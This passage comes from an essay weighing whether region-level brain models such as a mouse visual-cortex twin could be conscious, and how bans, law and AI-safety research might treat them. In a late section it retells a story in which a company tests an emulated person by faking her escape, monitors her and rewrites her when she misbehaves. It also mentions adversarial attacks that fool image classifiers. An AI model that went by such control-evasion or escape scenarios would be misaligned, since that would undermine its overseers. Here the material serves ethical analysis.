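The best approach is probably to set limits on the combined system and use reviews to enforce them. Regulators would need to define what counts as one system, and a cautious definition would include all models that can affect one another, directly or through other models. Indirect links matter because a shared third part can coordinate two others. *Interhemispheric functional connectivity* describes a patient in whom some networks still spanned both hemispheres decades after surgeons had cut the direct links, probably because of connections below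 the cortex. To allow for higher-order theories, the definition should also cover models joined by a one-way feed if the receiving model monitors another.

Under this approach, two approved models could share files without a new review. Connecting them in both directions would require a new review, and the board could use a short list of combinations to decide when to call in outside experts. Whoever connects the models would need to be responsible for applying, because a laboratory that has published its model may never learn what other people attach to it.

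## Consciousness indicators and proposed moratoriums

A board that reviews brain models, joined or separate, needs some way to judge how likely a model is to be conscious. The leading method, from Butlin, Long and colleagues' *Consciousness in Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is to list features that scientific theories link to consciousness, called indicator properties, and check which of them an AI system has. Several proposals for restricting research rely on judgements of this kind, though hardly any were written with brain models in mind.

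### How the indicator method works

The indicator method assumes computational functionalism, which Butlin and colleagues adopt as a working hypothesis for practical reasons. If functionalism is false, we may learn little about whether a program is conscious by inspecting its computations. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Consciousness and AI* adds that even if functionalism is true, ordinary computers could be unable to run the right computations if some of them are analogue. *Can we assess consciousness in AI?* compares functionalism with the view that consciousness is biological, and questions whether we can judge that any particular AI is conscious.

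Butlin and colleagues judge whether an AI system might be conscious by how it works, because developers can train AI to imitate conscious behaviour. Their 2023 list has 14 indicators, most of which come from recurrent processing theory, global workspace theory and higher-order theories. One comes from attention schema theory, which holds that the brain uses a simplified model of its own attention to control it. Another is predictive coding, in which a perceptual system predicts its own input and corrects its errors. The last two are agency and embodiment.

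The list leaves out integrated information theory, which is incompatible with the working hypothesis. Merker's brainstem theory has no indicator of its own. Butlin and colleagues count it only as extra support for agency and embodiment. A board that relied on the list would therefore give no special attention to a brainstem model.

A system with more indicators is a better candidate for consciousness, but no set number is enough to establish that it is conscious. Confidence that it is should depend on how closely its computations match a theory of consciousness, and on how credible that theory and functionalism are. Some indicators add little by themselves, such as recurrence, which may be necessary for consciousness but is also present in much ordinary software.

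The journal version of 2025 keeps the same groups of theories, according to Florentin Koch (2026), in *Calibration and transfer in indicator-based assessments of artificial consciousness*. Each indicator changes the probability that a system is conscious, which Koch writes as

posterior odds = prior odds × P(indicator | conscious) / P(indicator | not conscious)

Suppose a reviewer starts with odds of 1 to 999 that a video-processing network is conscious, and thinks that all conscious systems have recurrence and that half of comparable non-conscious systems have it too. Finding recurrence doubles the odds to 2 to 999, a probability of about 0.2%. The reviewer can't simply multiply the odds again for predictive coding, because predictive coding entails recurrence and the same evidence would count twice.

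Koch's main objection is that nobody can check probabilities like these. Researchers would need to test them on artificial systems already known to be conscious or not, and no such set exists. The probabilities may still be reasonable estimates.

### Scoring three brain models

The table applies the 2023 list to the digital twin of mouse visual cortex, the Fugaku simulation of the whole mouse cortex, and an embodied twin that nobody has built yet. The embodied twin would be the same visual model, trained further by reinforcement learning to earn rewards through trial and error while steering a virtual mouse. The verdicts are not Butlin and colleagues'. "Unclear" means the design might support the property but the available evidence doesn't settle it.

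| Indicator | Digital twin | Whole cortex | Embodied twin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recurrence in perception | Yes: its memory network reuses its earlier state at each frame | Yes | Yes |
| Organised, integrated perception | Unclear: it finds features at each location, but its training didn't require it to separate objects from background | No | Unclear |
| Specialised modules working in parallel | Partly: separate modules handle gaze and arousal, but both feed one pipeline | Unclear | Partly |
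| Limited workspace with selective attention | No: its modules don't compete for a shared space | Unclear | No |
| Global broadcast | No: later modules send nothing back to earlier ones | Unclear | No |
| Attention that calls on modules in turn for complex tasks | No: it has one task and a fixed order of steps | Unclear | No |
| Noisy, imaginative or top-down perception | No: it has no imagination and adds no noise | Unclear | No |
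| Monitoring that tells reliable perception from noise | No: nothing in it judges the core's output | Unclear | No |
| Action guided by beliefs that this monitoring updates | No: it has neither beliefs nor actions | No | No |
| Sparse and smooth coding | Partly: smooth, like all deep networks, but perhaps not sparse | Unclear | Partly |
| A model of its own attention | No: it estimates where a mouse is looking, which is a fact about the mouse | Unclear | No |
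| Predictive coding | No: it predicts a mouse's neurons, not its own next input | Unclear | No |
| Agency | No: its training rewarded accuracy, not progress towards a goal | No | Yes |
| Embodiment | No: it hasn't learned how its outputs change its inputs | No | Unclear |

The twin clearly has one of the 14 indicators, recurrence, which is among the weakest. Butlin and colleagues name the LSTM, the type of memory network the twin uses, as an example of recurrence that already exists in AI. They describe a weaker reading of recurrent processing theory, which requires only that the program process information repeatedly, and a stronger one, which requires physical components to feed signals back to themselves, as neurons do. They use the weaker reading, which Lamme told them is compatible with his theory, so the twin passes. It would fail on the stronger reading, as would almost any neural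 network on ordinary hardware.

According to the same paper, it is doubtful that visual areas kept active in a dish would be conscious. This supports premise 1, the claim that a model of an isolated region isn't a subject of experience. Lamme's theory may therefore explain which visual states are conscious in a creature that already meets some background conditions, without implying that visual cortex alone is enough for consciousness. If so, an emulation of visual cortex is a weaker candidate than the theory first suggests.

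The released version of the twin also has "attention" in the machine-learning sense, meaning that the network gives different weights to different parts of its input. This is different from selecting what enters a workspace. An ethics board that scored the model from a list of its components could easily mistake one for the other.

The embodied twin scores higher because of its training. Butlin and colleagues define agency and embodiment by what a system has learned, because a functionalist can't make consciousness depend on what is outside the computer. Connecting the existing twin to a virtual mouse would therefore change none of its 14 scores. Training it to pursue rewards would give it agency, and might give it a model of how its movements change its visual input.

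That second gain isn't guaranteed. Butlin and colleagues discuss a virtual rodent from 2019 that learned to control a body with 38 degrees of freedom in four tasks. Its environment changed only when it acted, and it may have solved the tasks with a few stock movements such as running and jumping, so they couldn't tell whether it had learned a model of its own body. An embodied twin that had to dodge moving hawks would be more likely to need such a model.

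Agency also matters for premise 2, since the 14 indicators concern consciousness, not suffering. Butlin and colleagues suspect that many conscious agents would have pleasant or unpleasant experiences because agents must evaluate their options. But *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* warns that building recurrence or learning from feedback into a machine does not by itself establish that it has feelings.

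The method works worst for the whole-cortex simulation, which gets nine verdicts of "unclear". A real mouse's cortex may well have a workspace, and the simulation copies much of the anatomy. But the simulation receives no images and performs no tasks, so nothing shows whether its regions function as they do in a mouse. Butlin and colleagues acknowledge that even knowing an AI system's architecture, training and behaviour is sometimes not enough to score it, and that researchers may have to examine what its internal activity represents.

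### Giving credit for resemblance

The whole-cortex simulation ranks last of the three by its clear and partial scores. That seems wrong, because it is the only one whose parts correspond to neurons and affect one another roughly as neurons do. Butlin and colleagues designed the method for AI systems, which have no animal ancestors, so a system does not score higher for being copied from a brain.

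We have reasons to think an animal is conscious if it is closely related to us and behaves in complex ways, even without settling which theory of consciousness is right. A faithful emulation would inherit some of that evidence. If mice are conscious because of some feature of their neural organisation that no theory has identified, a close enough copy would have that feature too, but a checklist drawn from today's theories would miss it.

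*Whole Brain Emulation as an Anchor for AI Welfare* uses similar reasoning. It argues that functionalists should accept that an emulated person clearly matters morally, and should judge other systems by the computational features they share with that emulation. *Agnosticism About Artificial Consciousness* (2024) is more sceptical. It argues that we should remain agnostic about an AI that had all 14 indicators, but restricts the argument to AI that works on the same principles as current systems. It notes that people who think consciousness is biological tend to limit their doubts to conventional AI, and that a future system might be much more like an organism.

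Newer scoring schemes give resemblance some weight. *Initial results of the Digital Consciousness Model* (2026) combines many perspectives on consciousness, one of which looks for overall resemblance to how humans process information. Another attributes consciousness even to simple systems that use perception to steer a body towards goals, which would strengthen the case that the embodied twin is conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* arranges theories by how detailed a description of a system they require, from its outward behaviour to the whole organism in its environment. Its Bayesian model gives more weight to evidence of fine-grained organisation than to surface evidence. Its illustrative results for current language models range from below 0.01 to roughly 0.8, depending on the assumptions, so ethics boards should not treat the output of such a model as a measurement.

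Resemblance to a brain region is evidence of experience only to the extent that the original region could support experience without the rest of the brain. A test based on resemblance alone would rank the whole-cortex simulation far above the two twins, which would score about the same. It would also give a perfect score to a perfect copy of a cerebellum, which is probably not conscious.

Koch suggests comparing systems on three dimensions: what they are made of, how their parts affect one another, and how their activity unfolds over time. A simulation based on a connectome could be close to a brain in how its parts affect one another but far from it in what it is made of. Researchers could change one dimension at a time and see whether an indicator still behaves as it does in living brains. If it didn't, they would have reason to trust it less in software. Koch says an indicator that did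 would have passed a necessary test, but researchers still wouldn't know whether it tracks consciousness.

### Metzinger's moratorium

In *Artificial Suffering* (2021), the philosopher Thomas Metzinger calls for a global moratorium on synthetic phenomenology, meaning artificially created experience, until 2050. It would ban research that "directly aims at or knowingly risks the emergence of artificial consciousness" in non-biological systems. His main reason is that software can be copied and run quickly, so one mistake could cause an enormous amount of suffering. He intends the ban as a starting point that could be refined, lifted early or extended in light of further research.

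The digital twin falls outside this wording on any ordinary reading. Wang and colleagues aimed to predict neural activity, and a network with one weak indicator of consciousness is hardly a known risk. The Fugaku simulation is harder to classify because studying consciousness is one of its advertised uses, but researchers can study consciousness without aiming to create it.

Whether the moratorium would cover an awake emulation of the whole cortex depends on the word "knowingly". A team that had avoided the subject of consciousness could claim to know of no risk, while one that had read the main theories could hardly do so. The wording therefore gives laboratories an incentive not to investigate, which a duty to assess the risk before building would remove.

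### Birch's precautionary framework

Jonathan Birch's framework in *The Edge of Sentience* is based on a duty not to cause suffering gratuitously (through malice, recklessness or negligence) rather than on a fixed list of prohibited research. If something is a sentience candidate, the duty requires precautions in proportion to the risk. Birch would have panels of ordinary citizens, informed by experts, decide what is proportionate. They would ask whether a precaution is permissible in principle, adequate, no more than reasonably necessary, and consistent with how society treats similar risks.

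A panel might consider limiting an awake emulation of the whole cortex to 100 simulated hours. The limit is permissible, since it violates nobody's rights. It may be inadequate, because a model can suffer a great deal in 100 hours. It may also allow more time than necessary if the laboratory can answer its question in ten hours. Consistency is the most awkward test, because a society that licenses experiments in which mice live with damaged nerves for weeks would find it hard to justify a total ban on an emulation that is less likely to suffer.

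The digital twin is not a sentience candidate under Birch's framework. A faithful emulation of visual cortex would probably be an investigation priority, Birch's category for systems that are not candidates on present evidence but might become candidates with further research.

Birch also wants AI regulation to stay ahead of the technology. He proposes licences for companies that try to create artificial sentience candidates or whose work carries even a small risk of creating them. Read literally, the proposal could cover the makers of the Fugaku simulation, and perhaps Eon Systems, long before either had produced a candidate.

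Bradley and Saad take a stricter position, arguing for a strong presumption against creating and aligning systems that merit moral consideration, and for delaying their development until the ethical problems are solved. Their threshold is a non-negligible probability that a system merits such consideration. The twin falls well below that threshold, but an emulation of an awake cortex probably would not.

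### Principles for responsible research

Butlin and Lappas (2025) ask research organisations, rather than governments, to commit publicly to five principles. Under these principles, organisations should prioritise research that helps prevent AI systems from being mistreated. They should develop conscious systems only if doing so contributes significantly to that research and they have effective ways to minimise suffering. They should also proceed in phases and consult outside experts, share knowledge without helping irresponsible developers, and avoid overconfident claims about creating consciousness.

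A laboratory that uses the visual cortex twin isn't trying to develop a conscious system, so the second principle doesn't restrict it. But Butlin and Lappas think even organisations with no interest in consciousness need a policy, because they might create it by accident. Working in phases suits brain modelling, since a laboratory could add one region at a time and consult outsiders before adding a riskier one.

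The principle on sharing knowledge would be harder for neuroscientists to accept. The MICrONS data are public, but if a future release contained everything needed to run an awake cortex, this principle would favour controlled access. The principle on communication already applies to current work, and Eon's announcement that it had "uploaded a fruit fly" is a good example of the kind of claim companies should avoid under it.

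The principles are voluntary and don't specify how much evidence should trigger which precaution. *When Should We Protect AI?* (2026) tries to fill that gap by sorting the indicators into five dimensions relevant to welfare, then using thresholds and a graded scale to turn scores into duties. Applied to brain models, this method would overlook resemblance, as the indicators do.

### What the law covers

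No government appears to restrict software on the grounds that it might be conscious. The European Union's AI Act defines an AI system broadly enough to include the digital twin, which infers predictions from its inputs. But the Act exempts systems developed and used solely for scientific research, and even without that exemption it would not protect an emulated mouse, because it is about risks to people.

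Some American states have moved in the other direction. Idaho and Utah have laws against treating AI as a legal person. An Ohio bill introduced in 2025 would declare AI systems nonsentient for all purposes under state law. It defines AI as software that can simulate humanlike cognitive functions, and it is unclear whether this includes a digital model of a mouse's visual cortex. If it does, the model would be legally nonsentient without anyone having examined it.

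Laws on animal research protect animals according to their species and stage of development. The EU's 2010 directive covers live non-human vertebrates, mammal foetuses in the last third of development, and cephalopods such as octopuses. The British law on animal experiments protects living vertebrates and cephalopods. Britain's Animal Welfare (Sentience) Act 2022 adds crabs and lobsters to the animals whose welfare the government must consider, and ministers can extend it to other invertebrates, such as snails, but not to software. In the United States, the Animal Welfare Act excludes mice bred for research, although laboratories with federal health funding must follow a separate policy that includes them.

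An emulated mouse isn't a living animal, so it doesn't belong to a protected species. The European directive requires scientists to use a satisfactory alternative to live animals wherever possible. If emulations become good enough, the law would therefore encourage laboratories to move painful experiments from mice to emulations, without requiring them to check whether the emulations could suffer.

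Rules on organoids depend on the tissue and where it is. The International Society for Stem Cell Research's 2021 guidelines require extra review for transplants into animals but exempt most organoids in a dish, because there was no evidence that neural organoids were conscious or felt pain. According to the guidelines, this could change as organoids mature or as scientists join several together. A model has no tissue or stage of development, but a rule could be based on its recorded origin.

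### Three ways to word a ban

In Bradley and Saad's story of Emma, governments pass a badly worded ban after a series of disasters. It forbids any AI more advanced than a fictional GPT-7, as measured by the relevant benchmarks. About forty years later, a company legally builds Emma, a brain emulation that doesn't exceed those benchmarks during development. The ban, which was meant to protect people from AI, therefore doesn't cover the system most likely to suffer.

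A ban aimed at preventing suffering could use one of these wordings:

- **Purpose:** nobody may build a system in order to create consciousness.
- **Indicator:** nobody may run a system that clearly has two or more of the 14 indicators.
- **Biological source:** nobody may run a model whose wiring or settings come from the brain of an animal that can suffer.

To compare them, suppose that a ban should cover every model that deserves at least an ethical review and no others. On the evidence so far, every model in the table needs a review except today's twin and an emulation of the cerebellum.

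| Model | Deserves review | Purpose | Indicator | Biological source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Today's digital twin | No | Allowed | Allowed | False alarm |
| Cerebellum emulation | No | Allowed | Possible false alarm | False alarm |
| Embodied twin trained with rewards | Yes | Miss | Caught | Caught |
| Fugaku simulation | Yes | Miss | Miss | Caught |
| Faithful, awake whole-cortex emulation | Yes | Miss | Caught if anyone tests it | Caught |
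| Upper-brainstem emulation | Yes | Miss | Possible miss | Caught |
| Engineered workspace with no brain data | Yes | Caught only if consciousness was the aim | Caught | Miss |

The wording based on purpose produces no false positives among these brain models but misses nearly everything, because all their developers can truthfully say they want to understand vision, epilepsy or pain. It would mostly apply to people who announce that they are trying to build a conscious machine, including those with no chance of succeeding.

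A moratorium based on consciousness indicators could ban an emulation of the cerebellum, the brain region that seems least important for consciousness. Many neuroscientists think the cerebellum predicts how movements will change what the animal senses, which is close to the definition of embodiment. If the emulation is also recurrent, it could meet a threshold of two indicators. So could many ordinary game-playing programs, since any recurrent network trained by reinforcement learning has both recurrence and agency. Raising the threshold to three would exempt these programs, but it would also allow the embodied twin.

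The indicator wording covers systems with no biological source, which the biological wording would miss. *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* reports that researchers have already built one such system, which aims to implement all the workspace indicators.

For brain models, the biological wording produces no misses in the table, and regulators could enforce it using records of where the data came from. But it is far too broad, because it would prohibit nearly all computational neuroscience based on recordings from mammals, including TRIBE v2. If humans count as animals that can suffer, it would also prohibit the decoders that let some paralysed people speak or move a cursor through an implant. Limiting it to wiring would exempt the twin and the decoders, along with any future model that learned a cortex's dynamics from recordings alone.

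None of the three wordings would make a good ban, but the biological one would work well as a trigger for a short notification. In it, a laboratory would declare the source of its data, the regions in its model, the state the model will run in, and any training with rewards or signals of damage. Most models, including today's twin, would need nothing more. The Fugaku simulation and the embodied twin would go to a review board, which could use the indicators as one kind of evidence. Engineered systems would need a separate trigger.

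### Whether to exempt research

Nearly all region-level models are research models, so a ban would either stop the field or, if it exempted research, hardly affect it. One argument for exempting research is that these models help explain how cortex is organised and could replace some experiments on animals whose capacity to suffer is much less in doubt. They might also help test the theories that regulators need. Butlin and Lappas accept that even a conscious system could be worth building if it contributed enough to preventing mistreatment. Animal research is a precedent, since governments license experiments that certainly cause some suffering.

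The first argument against a research exemption is that it would permit almost all the harm done to Emma, because that harm happens before the company has anything to sell. Limiting the exemption to non-commercial organisations wouldn't have helped her either, because her makers are technically a non-profit.

Researchers don't always notice the ethical question. Bradley and Saad cite Jung and colleagues, who used a supercomputer in 2024 to simulate the brain networks involved in Parkinson's disease. They remarked in passing that virtual interventions, unlike those on human subjects, have no limitations. That attitude was probably harmless for their model, but it would be dangerous in a laboratory simulating chronic pain in an awake emulation of cortex and brainstem.

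Animal research offers a better model than a blanket exemption. Scientists are exempt from ordinary cruelty laws only for approved procedures, and they have to show that the expected benefit justifies the harm and that no gentler method would work. A licence for a high-risk brain model could likewise cover only a particular study that a board had examined, with limits on the regions, the running time and the training. It shouldn't pass to whoever downloads a copy, and a company that wanted to use the same model in a product would have to apply again.

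## Whether region models keep the AI-safety value of emulation

Premise 5 is that a region-level model keeps most of the AI-safety value of emulating a brain. Supporters of emulation make at least four different claims about that value:

- An emulated person would have human values, so people could trust it, or at least question it.
- Brain-like systems would be easier to understand than other AI.
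- AI that copied the brain's perception would be harder to fool.
- If engineers learned how the brain generates motives, they could build good ones into machines.

### An emulated person as a safer kind of AI

In 2014 Nick Bostrom gave three reasons for thinking that emulating human brains would be a safer route to general AI than the alternatives: people have long experience of reasoning about other people, an emulation would inherit human motives, and emulation needs so much scanning equipment that society would have advance warning. Mineault and colleagues summarise these reasons and point out a flaw in each. An emulation might run too fast for anyone to follow, human motives include aggression and the desire for power, and early emulations could speed up work on later ones. They reply that emulation only has to be safer than the other routes. They also cite a workshop that judged emulation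 potentially the most valuable contribution neuroscience could make to AI safety, but also the least feasible.

A region-level model can't replace an emulated person in this role. A model of visual cortex, for example, has no values for an AI system to inherit and can't explain a decision. It could help with the smaller task of predicting how people will perceive a situation, which an AI system needs to do when it works with them. But a system could predict when a driver will fail to notice a cyclist without caring about the cyclist's safety.

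A model would need language, memory and motives to hold a conversation about its values, and these together involve most of the brain. So the first claim fails almost completely for any model small enough for premise 1 to be secure.

### Looking inside a brain-like system

Brain-like systems may not be easier to understand than other artificial networks. Researchers can already inspect everything inside an artificial network, which they can't do with a living brain. Mineault and colleagues suggest that a brain's design might still help, because its areas specialise, neurons that respond alike often sit together, and artificial networks may pack many more unrelated features into each unit than brains do.

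A region-level model could combine the brain's organisation with the full access that software allows. For example, researchers could use a twin of the whole primate visual system to trace how that system forms representations that are hard to fool. This works only if the model's internals resemble the brain's, but the digital twin of mouse visual cortex processes video differently from a mouse. *How 'Neural' is a Neural Foundation Model?* argues from control theory that researchers have to look inside a model before they can count on it to behave sensibly with unfamiliar inputs.

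Researchers can get much of this benefit without emulating anything. Neuroscientists' methods, such as finding the input that most excites a unit, already work on ordinary AI. Researchers can use them to look for hidden faults, or to tell whether a language model's wrong answer came from ignorance or deception. A region-level model might help researchers practise and improve these methods, and it would keep most of the value of the second claim, but that value is modest even for a whole-brain emulation.

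### The roadmap's plan for sensory twins

In *NeuroAI for AI Safety*, a roadmap for neuroscientists and funders, Mineault and colleagues assess eight proposals against three goals from a framework that DeepMind introduced in 2018. The goals are robustness (coping with unexpected inputs), specification (doing what people intend) and assurance (letting people check the system). A few of the proposals aim to help with all three by simulating whole minds. The proposal closest to today's region-level models, "sensory digital twins", aims only at robustness.

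The plan is to record from an animal's sensory areas, train a twin on the recordings, work out how the twin represents the world so reliably, and build the same method into AI. To estimate how much recording this would take, Mineault and colleagues pooled results from ten studies of visual cortex. They found that accuracy follows an S-shaped curve:

accuracy = σ(a × log(t) + c), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

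Here accuracy is the share of a neuron's repeatable response that the model explains, t is the recording time, and a and c are constants fitted to the data. Extending the curves to 80% accuracy gives about 3 hours of recording for V1 in macaque monkeys, 8 hours for V1 in mice and 26 hours for V4, a middle stage of the macaque visual system. A single session with modern electrodes lasts up to three or four hours, so one session could be enough for macaque V1, but V4 would need recordings over several days.

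These are best-case figures, because most of the studies tested their models on images like those used in training. They also depend on a good shared core. If a core can capture at most 70% of a neuron's repeatable response, recording more from that neuron will not get the model to 80%. In the roadmap's analysis, cores improve with data far more slowly than the part fitted to each neuron. The remedy is to pool recordings from many animals, as Wang and colleagues did.

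The most useful twin for AI safety would be a human one, but surgeons rarely place electrodes in human visual cortex, and brain scans can't show single neurons. Mineault and colleagues suggest training a model on macaque data first and then adjusting it with human scans, but they call the path to humans more speculative.

### Training AI to see more like an animal

Researchers have tested the robustness claim most directly. In an adversarial attack, someone deliberately alters an image in a way people can't notice but that makes a network misread it. In the roadmap's example, a network confidently labels an altered photograph of a chihuahua as a microwave.

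Li, Brendel and colleagues (2019), in *Learning From Brains How to Regularize Machines*, tried to reduce this weakness with data from mice. They showed the animals 5,100 photographs while recording about 8,000 neurons at a time in V1, and trained a model to predict the responses. For each pair of photographs, they calculated how similar the predicted responses were. They then trained an image classifier to reduce two errors at once:

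total error = classification error + α × mismatch with the mouse's similarities

The number α sets how much the mouse data count. The network's error rises when it represents two photographs very differently but the mouse's neurons respond to them similarly.

On test images with the heaviest random noise, the mouse-guided network was right about 50% of the time, compared with about 20% for an ordinary network, though it was slightly less accurate on clean images. When Li and colleagues used the raw recordings instead of the model's predictions, they did not see the same improvement, because the recordings were too noisy. This is good evidence that a region-level model can contribute something to AI that the recordings alone can't.

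The results for adversarial attacks were weaker. Li and colleagues measured the smallest change to the pixels that would fool each network, on a scale where black is 0 and white is 1. The median was 0.0025 for the ordinary network and 0.0034 for the mouse-guided one. A control network trained on scrambled similarities reached 0.0030, so about half of the small gain did not depend on what the mouse's neurons encode. The standard defence is adversarial training, in which engineers attack the network during training and teach it the right answers. A network trained this way reached 0.029, more than eight times the mouse-guided figure. However, the mouse-guided network had never seen an attack in training, while adversarial training tends to protect mainly against the kind of attack it uses.

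Mineault and colleagues list similar experiments with macaques. The table gives the gains in percentage points over the same network without brain data.

| Brain data | How researchers used them | Test | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 8,000 mouse V1 neurons | Matched similarities between images | Random noise | 22.5 |
| 188 macaque neurons from inferior temporal cortex, which is important for recognising objects | Matched the network's internal activity | Attack changing each pixel by up to 0.001 | 20.9 |
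| The same 188 neurons | The same method | Attack of up to 0.002 on an unfamiliar set of photographs | 11.1 |
| 102 macaque V1 neurons | Set up a V1-like first stage for an ordinary network | Strong attack | 37.1 |
| 458 macaque V1 neurons | Trained the network to predict the neurons as a second task | Distorted images | 9.0 |

The largest gain came from putting a simple model of V1 in front of an ordinary network. That is encouraging for premise 5, since hardly anyone would worry that such a component could suffer. But all these comparisons used undefended networks, and some of the attacks were very weak. A change of 0.001 is about a quarter of one step on the usual 256-level grey scale, whereas tests of serious defences commonly allow four or eight steps.

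Mineault and colleagues compared brain data with adversarial training, the standard defence, in a simulation where a robust artificial network stood in for the brain. They trained "student" networks on a toy recognition task and then attacked them. With the smallest training set, an ordinary student scored 45%, one that also matched the robust network's internal activity scored 62%, and one with adversarial training scored 68%. Combining both methods added at most one point to adversarial training alone, a gain engineers could get by roughly doubling the computing power. In a second simulation with more realistic images, the benefit of matching internal activity shrank and then disappeared as they added noise to the activity. They conclude that brain data offer a "rather narrow" direct path to robustness, but they hope that understanding the brain's methods will inspire better algorithms.

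Recent work with human brain scans suggests that the choice of region matters. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, analysed networks trained to match scans from seven visual areas. Networks matched to later areas resisted adversarial attacks better than those matched to V1, and scrambled scans didn't give the same benefit. If robustness builds up through the visual system, a model of V1 alone would miss much of it.

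Nobody yet knows why guidance from later areas helps. One idea was that it makes networks rely less on fine detail and more on coarse or medium-scale patterns, as people do. The more robust networks in the study did rely more on both kinds of pattern, and reliance on medium-scale patterns had a correlation of 0.98 with robustness. But when Shao and colleagues trained new networks to favour medium-scale patterns directly, the networks became easier to fool, and favouring coarse patterns helped only a little. The researchers suspect that the benefit comes from how the brain arranges whole categories of objects relative to one another, which would be harder to copy than a preference for one kind of pattern.

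Adversarial training may produce robustness in a different way from the brain. *Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) compared nine adversarially trained networks with neurons in macaque visual cortex and found that the networks resembled one another but not the neurons. Other studies cited by Mineault and colleagues found robust networks more brain-like than ordinary ones, so the answer may depend on the measure. If the brain does work differently, it may have a method that engineers haven't found. According to the roadmap, the best-defended networks still lag behind people even on small images, and reaching human level on ordinary photographs could take many times the computing power used for GPT-4. That gap is the best argument for continuing the research, but no experiment described here shows a brain-guided network beating the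 standard defence.

### Motives and the parts a cautious team would remove

Mineault and colleagues also summarise a proposal by Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, that researchers work out the circuits behind social and moral instincts, edit them and install the result in AI. Byrnes divides the brain into two subsystems. The learning subsystem, which he puts at about 96% of the brain, includes the cortex and acquires its knowledge during life. The steering subsystem is mostly the hypothalamus and brainstem. Genes largely fix its wiring, and it supplies the rewards that train the rest. Byrnes traces all human goals to "relatively simple, genetically hardcoded circuits" in the steering subsystem. Adam Marblestone, a neuroscientist and co-author of the roadmap, favours a similar view of the brain.

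The hypothalamus and brainstem are also among the first structures a team would leave out to prevent suffering. If Byrnes is right, an emulation of the cortex alone would include much of what lets a person learn and plan, but not what makes a person care about anyone. Engineers who used it as an agent would have to give it motives themselves, which emulation was supposed to make unnecessary.

The two systems may be less separate than this suggests. A young songbird memorises an adult's song and then practises. When it sings better than expected, certain neurons release more dopamine, a chemical involved in learning from reward, and when it sings worse they release less. The adult's song serves as the standard, and brain areas comparable to our cortex help compute how well the young bird's song matches it. Human concern for fairness or honesty probably also depends on both learning and instinct.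 To study how such a value develops, researchers would want a model containing both cortex and steering circuits, the combination that most theories treat as a candidate for consciousness.

An advocate of partial emulation can reply that researchers don't need to run reward circuits as part of a whole brain to understand them. They can map the wiring in dead tissue, or infer what an animal values from its choices. They can also record dopamine neurons in a living animal and work backwards. In a standard theory these neurons signal a prediction error:

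δ = r + γ × V(next) − V(now)

Here r is the reward, V is how much future reward the animal expects in a situation, and γ discounts future reward. Suppose the animal expected 5 before the event, its discounted expectation afterwards is 4, and the neurons signal an error of 2. The reward must then have been 3. Mineault and colleagues recommend exploring this method but warn that dopamine neurons don't all carry the same signal and that their signals depend on the animal's internal state.

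The roadmap also describes general features of biological rewards that engineers could copy without emulating anyone. Many rewards shrink as a need is met. Suppose an animal's thirst is the square of its water shortage, and its reward for drinking is the drop in thirst. If it starts four units short, the first four units of water are worth 7, 5, 3 and 1, and a fifth is worth −1. An AI that valued paperclips in this way would lose interest after making enough of them. It might still do great harm to make sure it never ran short, so this feature alone would not make it safe.

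The reply is a good one for early research, but eventually someone has to check that a proposed set of drives produces kind behaviour, and the obvious way is to run them in an agent that learns. That agent would have something that works like pleasure and pain, even if none of its code came from a brain. Leaving the steering circuits out of emulations could therefore move the welfare problem into AI development without solving it. If Merker is right, running a brainstem model by itself isn't clearly safe either.

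Brain recordings may also fail to reveal a brain region's objective. Researchers often try to infer it by training networks on different tasks and comparing how well they predict neural activity. One team found that a network trained to predict the next word and one trained to translate German into English predicted English speakers' brain responses equally well. Mineault and colleagues report hardly any progress in six years on nine public tests of how well vision networks match the brain. If recordings of reward circuits are similarly ambiguous, engineers could give a model plausible motives that differ from human ones in important ways.

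### What alignment would do to Emma

So far, a whole emulation looks far more valuable for AI safety than a part. But Bradley and Saad give a reason to doubt that anyone could ethically use one for this purpose. In their story, the company that builds the emulation Emma tries to make her safe with methods that AI developers already use or foresee. It tests her by making her believe that she has escaped, then erases her memory and adjusts her if she behaves badly. It also causes her stress or fear whenever she has unwanted thoughts, and sells her labour once she is reliable.

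Bradley and Saad identify ten wrongs in this treatment of Emma: creating her for such a purpose, destroying copies of her, making her suffer, deceiving her, brainwashing her, spying on her, exploiting her, confining her, stunting her abilities and denying her any political voice. Several seem hard to avoid. For instance, the company can't learn how Emma would behave when free without convincing her that she is. Because of these wrongs, Bradley and Saad hold a presumption against creating and aligning such beings, though they don't claim that it can't be done ethically.

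The company could try to compensate Emma with pleasure, but Bradley and Saad reply that a colleague who punches you in the nose still wrongs you even if he once helped you get a raise. The company could also argue that a less scrupulous rival would otherwise get there first, but if every company reasoned this way, they would create the race they fear. The argument doesn't require certainty that Emma is conscious. Bradley and Saad think it would be unreasonable to put the chance that she has interests comparable to a person's below 1%. Her last stage of testing alone lasts about 10 billion subjective years across all her copies, so even a 1% chance amounts to an expected 100 million years of possible mistreatment.

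Their list can also be applied to region-level models, which they don't discuss. The argument clearly doesn't apply to the digital twin of mouse visual cortex, which has no goals to correct, no beliefs to manipulate and a negligible chance of being a moral patient. Some of the charges, such as exploitation, wouldn't apply to an awake emulation of the whole cortex that only responds to stimuli, but its makers might still wrong it by creating it, destroying it or making it suffer. If they trained it to act as an agent, they could also deceive or brainwash it.

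Disabling the circuits for pain would address only one of the ten wrongs. Bradley and Saad consider giving Emma a "disabled pain center" but argue that this would probably impair her, making her life worse and her work less useful. They add that the less a mind resembles ours, the harder it is to rule out harms we can't imagine. This is a particular problem for large partial emulations, which might be enough like a brain to be conscious but too unlike a person for anyone to know what would be bad for them.

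The argument helps premise 5 in one way. If nobody could ethically align an emulated person, then much of the safety value that a partial model lacks could never have been obtained ethically. A region-level model should therefore be compared with what researchers could learn from emulations without turning them into workers, and it does better by that standard. Researchers can use it to study robust vision without having to align an agent. Bradley and Saad suggest that a ban on more advanced AI could leave room for narrow tools, or that governments could prohibit only systems that combine signs of moral status with dangerous abilities.

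### Making AI more capable

Findings from brain research could also speed up AI development. Making a drone harder to fool makes it safer but also a better weapon, and a discovery about how the cortex learns from few examples would interest AI companies. Mineault and colleagues say they prefer approaches that improve safety without drastically increasing capability, but anyone can use a method once it is published.

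The danger looks small for vision at present. The mouse-guided network gained robustness but lost a little ordinary accuracy. Mineault and colleagues also cite evidence that image classifiers have become less brain-like as they have become more accurate, so companies evidently don't need to copy the brain to make progress.

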